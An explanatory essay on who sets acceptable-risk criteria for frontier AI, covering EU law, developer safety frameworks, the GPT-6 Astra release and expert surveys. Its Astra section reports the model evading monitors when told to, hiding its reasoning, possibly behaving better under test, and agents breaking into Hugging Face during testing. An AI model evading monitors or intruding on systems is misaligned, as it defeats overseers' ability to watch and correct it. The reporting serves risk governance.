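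The same measure requires the company to describe whether and how outside input, including from governments, affects its decision to go ahead, but the company can comply by stating that it considers no outside input.

### The written reasons

Measure 7.2 requires a company to give the AI Office a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside views or independent testers informed it. A full record of the decision would also include the options the company rejected and the trade-offs it made.

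The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if it assumed that few attackers could bypass its filters, the spread of an easy way to do so would undermine the case for release. The company would then have to update its report, much as the scientists on Montserrat did after each significant event.

The AI Office does not have to approve a company's reasons before a release, and may receive them only on the day of release. The public sees less, because a company must publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. Europeans will usually have to trust the AI Office to check an AI company's reasoning, whereas anyone could check the US energy department's reasoning about waste sites.

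### The separate test for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the AI Act has a different test for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a university place. The developer must manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". The Code requires a company to meet criteria it sets itself, whereas Article 9 requires further improvement where feasible. A recruitment tool whose bias is within the developer's limit could still fail if a feasible design change would make it fairer.

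A recruitment tool also has an intended purpose and an identifiable group of people exposed to it, which makes the judgement easier than for a general-purpose model. But its developer still has to combine different kinds of harm, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and Article 9 has no formula for this either.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). When enforcement began, the European Commission announced a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

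### The argument for reasonableness

The Commission's first draft of Article 9 of the AI Act required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, thought this unworkable because a developer can always add another safeguard. The phrase came from European law on medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers should not consider cost. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks, and some consultants told their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

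In practice, manufacturers could satisfy the rule by showing that their safeguards were "state of the art", which in that field meant something close to current good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the rule only appeared to avoid a value judgement, because it left the judgement to industry and technical committees, and industry practice can change for commercial reasons. They pointed to Google, which had announced it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to take to avoid losing ground to OpenAI.

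They preferred the European Parliament's wording, under which residual risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Courts that apply this standard in negligence cases consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs and how much it reduces the product's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour, for example, would prevent many deaths but remove most of the value of cars. Under the same standard, a reasonable developer would not release a system that is still too dangerous for the good it does after every feasible improvement.

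A company may judge it reasonable to save money by leaving a risk in place. Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed giving safety more weight than cost, as Britain's ALARP test does, but this helps less than it might because the test doesn't fix how much more. For civic legitimacy, they also proposed that people affected by a system have a say in what counts as acceptable, and that regulators with political authority guide the decision. They doubted that standards bodies could do this alone, since their members are mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights.

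The final Act only partly follows Fraser and Bello y Villarino's advice. It includes Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but leaves out "reasonably judged" and a clause about involving experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, so reasonableness helps determine which risks the developer must manage, but it is not the stated test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if other parts of the article softened it. A developer still cannot tell from the wording whether a feasible safeguard is compulsory if it doubles the price of a product.

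Whoever writes the technical standards may end up answering that question. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are mainly responsible for writing them, and their joint committee on AI has been drafting a risk-management standard to support Article 9. The Commission asked the standards bodies to involve civil society and people with expertise in fundamental rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino welcomed this, but noted that many civil society groups lack the money to take part and have little influence when they do.

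The EU has since given outside groups a larger advisory role. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum met for the second time in November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The Commission is also consulting on a template that some users of high-risk systems will have to complete before using them, to assess the effects on people's rights. Neither step gives the people affected a vote on how much risk is acceptable.

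The argument about legitimacy applies even more strongly to the Code, which covers larger harms and leaves the criteria to each company. Its preamble recommends that companies involve "expert or lay representatives of civil society" in understanding a model's effects. A company can follow that advice and still decide alone what chance of a catastrophe those people should bear.

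## How AI developers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

The European code leaves the criteria to each developer, so most of the limits on catastrophic AI risk are in the companies' own policies. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards are good enough, while Anthropic asks whether the benefits to the world justify the remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a High and a Critical capability threshold. OpenAI may release a model that reaches either threshold only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. The framework quantifies the severity of harm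 but not its probability, so readers can't tell how small the remaining risk has to be. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how confident the company must be in its safeguards.

Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy also lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the stricter ones on its own.

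| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Test for going ahead | Benefits to the world justify the remaining risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
| Outside input | Usually informal feedback; full review compulsory only in narrow circumstances | Independent opinions and tests if the company wants them |
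| Benefits | Part of the test | Not part of the test |
| Rivals' conduct | Can help justify going ahead, or require a delay | Can justify weaker safeguards, on three conditions |
| What the public sees | Risk Reports with some redactions, and a system card for each release | Test results, reasons for the release and, above the High threshold, information on safeguards, with some redactions |

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", which the company links to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define that phrase. The framework recommends standards of security against theft for these levels and gives reasons for its choices. For the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, the company calls its levels exploratory and says "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*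 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes these passages and gives the framework 12 per cent for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Anthropic scored 49 per cent and OpenAI 35 per cent.

### Outside reviewers and the weighing of benefits

Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can also request one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. They may publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

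An outside review can still embarrass the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR was criticizing the argument, which does not mean it thought the risk was high. In September Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's own rating of "low" for this risk. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, the trust did not request an outside review of the next Risk Report, in August.

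The benefits get less scrutiny than the risks. In its February report, Anthropic devoted about four pages to the good it does as a leading AI company, such as showing that safety practices are practical and informing the world about AI. It then devoted less than a page to the overall risk assessment and the decision that the benefits justify the risks. The benefits it described come mostly from Anthropic's being in the industry at all, so they would support almost any release that kept it among the leading companies. They don't help much in choosing between releasing a model now and in three months with better filters. In August the company said that its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test", according to an article carried by Webull.

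Both tests also rely on the safeguards running. The August report disclosed that, for about eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors may be less dangerous than the general public, but during those months Anthropic was taking a different risk from the one it had accepted.

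### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its test to a Critical model for the first time. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

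The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the rest. This partial pause was enough only if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It accepted the remaining risk in one sentence: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later. The table lists the main test evidence from that announcement and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and includes the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison.

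| Danger | Evidence for release | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers trick the model into helping | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber "jailbreak" tests; Sol refused 59% | About 1 request in 12 got past this layer |
| The model attacks systems on its own | Astra never took the bait in tests that tempted it to cheat by attacking nearby systems; Sol did in 56% of them | Behaviour outside the tests may differ |
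| The model oversteps its instructions | In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra got about half as many serious warnings as Sol | The other half |
| Nobody notices misbehaviour | Automatic monitors read the model's reasoning and can stop its work | Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to, and hides its reasoning better than Sol |

OpenAI also cited filters outside the model, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and a plan to let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first. Earlier that summer, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The company believed the safeguards it already used for public products would have prevented the break-in.

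Most of the evidence compares Astra with Sol, which shows that the safeguards improved but not that the risk fell. The share of jailbreak requests that succeeded fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. If a successful request to Astra is ten times as dangerous as one to Sol, the risk from jailbreaks has still roughly doubled. OpenAI's case depends on the other layers of safeguards offsetting any such increase, and neither announcement estimates the probability of severe harm with all the layers in place.

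A perfect test score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases, it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. At a 1 per cent failure rate, a million real tasks would produce 10,000 failures. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

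Outside experts had some influence on the biology tests. One test measures how well a model predicts the way mutations change how a human protein works, as a rough stand-in for the ability to design new pathogens. After surveying 14 experts and holding internal discussions, OpenAI decided that a score of 0.60 would suggest Critical ability, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI said the threshold was difficult to choose and is preliminary.

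### An outside assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published scores for the frameworks of twelve developers. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest standard). One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

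Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores for deciding how much risk to accept were even lower.

| Company | Stating a risk tolerance | Seeking outside or public guidance on it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 0% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Below 10% | 10% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | Below 10% | 0% |

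Meta ranked first because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but nothing equivalent for loss of control. A risk threshold must state both how severe a harm would have to be and how likely, and no company stated both. Google DeepMind got the highest score for outside guidance, 10 per cent, for mentioning published research and information from industry forums. That score did not require consulting the public.

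The researchers scored what companies had written, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They deliberately chose a demanding standard. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, and Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. But none of these points explains the zeros for consulting regulators or the public, since a company that had consulted them about its limits would have had good reason to mention it.

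### The case for and against marginal risk

Anthropic changed its policy mainly because one developer cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument from marginal risk fits Fischhoff's view that people choose between options. A company that holds back a model doesn't remove the danger from a rival's similar model, and may only deprive defenders and medical researchers of a useful tool. Some of its customers might also move to a product with worse filters.

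The trouble is that the baseline moves. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and every developer accepts a new model if it raises the chance by no more than 10 per cent above what existing models already allow. After 20 releases, the chance could be

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

times as high, or about 1 in 150 a year. Five developers that each release two models a year would get there in two years without any of them breaking the rule. If they had instead agreed never to let the risk more than double from its original level, they would have had to stop at the eighth release.

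Counting only the risk that a release adds can mislead even when the baseline for comparison stays the same. Suppose two developers are about to release equally dangerous models, and attackers need only one of them. Each developer can correctly say that its own release makes no difference, given the other's, so neither counts any of the risk that the two releases create together.

Both companies sometimes use fixed baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help with known biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But both also allow exceptions that depend on what rivals are doing now.

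OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but OpenAI also sets three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed the last condition, none could adopt weaker safeguards than a rival's, but one careless company could still lead the rest to weaken theirs to just above its own level.

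Anthropic requires itself to be more open when it uses the marginal-risk argument. It must say so if it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if it believes its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must explain how rivals compare, and both the board and the trust must approve it. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay to match its competitors' safety if every competitor with such a model can make that case.

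These rules make a moving baseline easier to notice, but they don't limit how far it can move. In Britain's nuclear scheme, a risk above the upper limit is intolerable whatever other operators do. Neither company's exception sets such a limit on total risk, and one company probably couldn't enforce one by itself. A developer can reasonably use marginal risk to choose among its own options, but it is a poor guide to how much danger the industry as a whole should be allowed to create.

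### Who should set the criteria

Koessler and colleagues propose starting with a risk threshold, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack, and using it to work out what to test for. Analysts would map how an attack could happen and estimate the level of AI ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, and the analysts would choose safeguards that should bring the risk back down. Companies would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions, because current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with this approach now, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk threshold.

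In 2012, the Norwegian risk researchers Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven argued on economic grounds that authorities should set the criteria for acceptable risk in the oil industry, where companies were writing their own. They reasoned that a major accident harms people outside the company, so the limit that is best for the company is looser than the one that is best for society.

A company may have no financial reason to buy a safeguard that would be worth its price to society. Suppose a spill would cost an oil company $100 million and everyone else $400 million, and a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a spill by one percentage point. The safeguard would save the company an expected $1 million, which is less than its price, but it would save society as a whole an expected $5 million. The gap could be far wider for an AI developer, because a company can't lose more than it owns,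 while a pandemic that its system helped cause could cost the world many times that. Liability law can make the company bear more of the loss, but only up to the amount it can pay.

Developers reply that they know their systems best and that the field moves too fast for fixed rules. There is good evidence for the second point. Anthropic once required a set margin between a model's abilities and a threshold, but dropped this requirement because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI has also retired several cybersecurity tests because its models had become too good at them.

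Flexible rules are also easier to get around. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, which depends on a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI's contribution were large but only offset a slowdown from other causes. This is sensible in that steady progress may not run out of control. But Mowshowitz now expects a developer to change its threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their rules miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He objects that a commitment is worth little if a company keeps it only while still agreeing with it.

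The developers' knowledge is a reason to let them design tests and safeguards, but it gives them no special claim to decide how many deaths to risk. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and determine whether each one's safety argument is adequate. The company therefore disagrees with Abrahamsen and Aven mostly about what to do until such oversight exists.

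### A dispute over what to measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A shared limit would partly address the marginal-risk problem, because no developer that kept to it could use a rival's more capable model as an excuse.

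Developers would need a common measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The standard formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or word fragments in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. The measure is cheap to calculate and has no maximum score for models to reach in the way they have reached the top of many other tests, though no model can predict text perfectly.

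Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

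Kaplan's objection to using perplexity as the only measure is strong, but a combination of measures might answer it. Any limit based on such measures would still be a capability threshold. To set it under this proposal, developers would need to agree among themselves on how much risk each level of capability brings and how much of that risk is acceptable.

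## What experts and the public say about who should set the limits

Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, AI developers would agree on limits among themselves. Two years earlier, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had asked AI experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts most firmly rejected a similar idea, that AI companies alone should set thresholds.

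### What the experts preferred

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran the survey in September and October 2024 with Oxford University and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They invited 379 people and 166 took part, though only about 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds. Most invitations went to the OECD's network of policy experts and the rest to prominent AI researchers. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter of the participants. Three in five participants lived in the United States, Britain or France, so most of the countries that an AI catastrophe could affect had few or no participants.

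The table gives the average answers, on a scale from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree".

| Question | Answer | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
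| | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Who should have input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | The people most affected | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |
| What should risk thresholds rest on? | Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| | Limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
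| | Risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

Mixed panels won partly because the statement included almost everyone, so few people had a reason to object. The statement didn't specify how a panel would decide if its members disagreed. The low score for governments is also hard to interpret because of the wording "solely by governments". HSE published its nuclear limits, invited comments and then made the final decision itself. An expert who approved of that arrangement could have rejected the wording because HSE consulted people, or accepted it because HSE made the decision. The low score is therefore compatible with Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds.

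The experts' answers about what thresholds should rest on are more troubling. One of the four options, expert opinion, meant surveying a varied group of experts on how much risk they would accept. The experts mildly favoured this option, although how much risk to accept is a question of value. None of the options proposed asking the public directly. The closest one was to infer people's tolerance from the risks they run in ordinary activities such as driving, and on average the experts neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Yet they were fairly positive about borrowing limits from other industries, even though HSE had justified its own limits largely by comparing them with ordinary risks at work, at home and on the roads.

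Participants also supported a scheme much like the British nuclear one. They wanted one threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and they wanted companies to keep reducing any risk in between until the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90). But they were neutral on average (0.00) on whether current risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against releasing a system above the upper threshold. The group therefore endorsed an upper limit without agreeing that exceeding it should block release. The average of zero could mean that most people had no firm view or that opposing views cancelled out.

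Participants had reservations, agreeing strongly that conflicts of interest can distort how thresholds are set (1.54), that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44) and that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). Participants from companies were less supportive of some outside checks. They rated the proposal that a company should notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold at 0.50, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They were also roughly neutral on whether capability thresholds should be derived from risk thresholds, which the others favoured.

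Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and so may have implied that they are desirable. Some participants questioned this in their written comments. The warning casts more doubt on the finding that experts want thresholds than on the finding that they don't want companies to set them alone.

### A public consultation with many specialists

The same project ran a public consultation on the OECD.AI website from July to October 2024. Anyone who logged in could answer its six open questions, and 45 people did. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers. Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker also responded, and their papers on computing thresholds were among the three that participants recommended most often. At least three of the 45 respondents also took part in the expert survey.

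Twelve participants stressed using expert assessment to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The questions covered methods, useful publications and what to require of systems that exceed a threshold, but not how much risk the participants would accept.

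Some of the experts doubted that the public could contribute much, because most people lack technical knowledge. That objection is much stronger for questions of fact than for how much risk is worth taking. To judge the latter, though, people would still need someone to explain the danger and the benefit.

### Other surveys with other options

Two other surveys also found little support for letting companies set the limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts in one of them wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or use of a model as soon as it breached a threshold. In comments published in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several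 of these experts doubted that companies under competitive pressure would stop.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered US voters and 120 machine-learning researchers on who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose an option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26 per cent of the voters and 15 per cent of the researchers chose technology companies. The survey team emailed 8,000 people to recruit the 120 researchers, so the researchers' answers may not represent the field.

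Mixed panels, third parties and international bodies each did well in surveys that offered them, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the options listed. The low support for companies is a more reliable finding, since it appeared under different wordings and among both experts and voters. But someone could want an international body to manage a risk, which includes testing models, enforcing rules and responding to accidents, and still want their own parliament to set the limit.

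### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

In a later project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about the risks themselves. In September 2025 the experts rated risks from a list of 24, each within their own specialities. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, and could give their reasons in writing. An expert who was fairly relaxed about a risk might put 60 points on "minor" and 2 on "catastrophic".

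In October the organisers showed the experts the spread of answers, with the anonymous reasons for them, and let the experts revise their ratings. The organisers repeated this in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The experts answered questions about two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The difference between the two sets of answers therefore doesn't measure how well any particular safeguard would work.

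Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With pragmatic mitigations, that probability fell to 12 per cent. The probability of a catastrophe from reckless competition between developers or states fell more, from about 17 to 7 per cent. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

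These figures are alarming, but "catastrophic" covered very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The organisers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per death. In 1986, managers at the US energy department used a figure of $4 million for a member of the public, 40 times as much. Saeri and colleagues concede that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent. Readers who assume that every catastrophe means a million deaths will overestimate how many deaths the experts expected.

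The study also can't give the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 per cent. If they were so closely linked that the less likely ones occurred only alongside the likeliest, the chance would be no more than 21.5 per cent, the figure for dangerous capabilities. The organisers didn't ask about combinations, and they warn readers not to infer that some catastrophe is probable.

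There is also little evidence of how accurate the experts are. The study had no calibration questions, so nobody knows whether events they give a 10 per cent chance happen 10 per cent of the time. Some experts had volunteered, and all rated the risks they specialise in, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these were for a far worse event, in one case 800 million deaths, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show who is right.

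### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each is to the risks and how responsible each is for addressing them. AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning members of the public, consumers and employees subject to decisions made with AI, had median scores of 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks. Developers were also moderately to highly vulnerable, but mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

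It is normal for people to face risks that others are responsible for controlling. Airline passengers, for example, are not responsible for the design of the wings. But aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which give manufacturers strong reasons to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues consider such mechanisms new or absent in AI. They describe the result as a moral hazard, in which a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to others. They also fear that developers and governments could fail together, because competitive pressure tempts companies to lobby for weaker rules.

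Being responsible for reducing a risk doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much of it other people should bear, and neither does technical knowledge. The Delphi study's responsibility score combined whether a group ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. The score doesn't measure anyone's right to set a limit, and a developer could score 5 mostly because it has the engineers.

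Saeri and colleagues note that better evidence could in principle settle some of the experts' remaining disagreements, such as who is exposed to a risk. It would not settle whether a cloud-computing company should answer for what AI agents do on its servers, because that disagreement is mostly about how far responsibility should extend along a supply chain.

### Why neither study supplies a limit

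A risk acceptance criterion has to state how much risk may be taken, and neither study does this. The thresholds survey collected opinions about who should set the criterion, who should advise them and what they should base it on. The Delphi study collected estimates of the risk. Even if both studies are right that a mixed panel should set the limit and that dangerous capabilities carry a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe with sensible safeguards, the panel would still need to decide whether to allow 12 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a million.

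The expert panel never said what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Saeri and colleagues partly fill this gap by writing that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance over five years as "intolerable". Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 48 a year. The loosest limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite was one in a million a year, for accidents that kill 1,000 people. If the experts meant a million deaths, few regulators in any industry would tolerate the risk, even if the estimate were a thousand times too high. That conclusion is less secure if they meant a financial loss of $100 billion, which a society might reasonably risk for a large enough benefit. In either case the limit comes from other industries, and Saeri and colleagues describe their own 10 per cent line as a reference level for comparing the risks.

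Experts can also overlook the value judgement behind a limit once it is expressed as a number. The OECD's account of a workshop at the AI Action Summit, attended by people from AI companies and the nuclear and aviation industries, describes thresholds as answers to the question of how safe is safe enough. It cautions that a precise probability can hide how much the answer depends on values, and calls for the public to help set thresholds.

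### What pollsters have asked the public

Researchers have often asked the public about AI, but rarely what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate. An American survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came fairly close by asking whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5 per cent disagreed that it would. Disagreeing implies only that some benefit could justify creating AI, so someone who would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster and someone who would accept only one in a million could both give that answer.

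Answers to survey questions about the pace of AI depend on how large people think the risk is, as well as on how much risk they would accept. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters thought the risks were likelier and more damaging than experts did, and more of them wanted to slow development down. This difference could arise even if both groups tolerate the same level of risk. Suppose a voter and an expert would each accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the voter believes the chance is 1 in 100 and the expert believes it is 1 in 10,000, only the voter will want to slow down.

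Other surveys measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event began, the median answer was about 50 per cent. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question. The gap is not surprising, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about this danger and AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys, but it does show how much such estimates depend on who is asked.

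The wording of a survey can matter too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey of researchers, and he argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that its questions promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. A survey on tolerable risk could draw the same complaint, because asking people what chance of extinction they would accept implies that there is a chance worth discussing.

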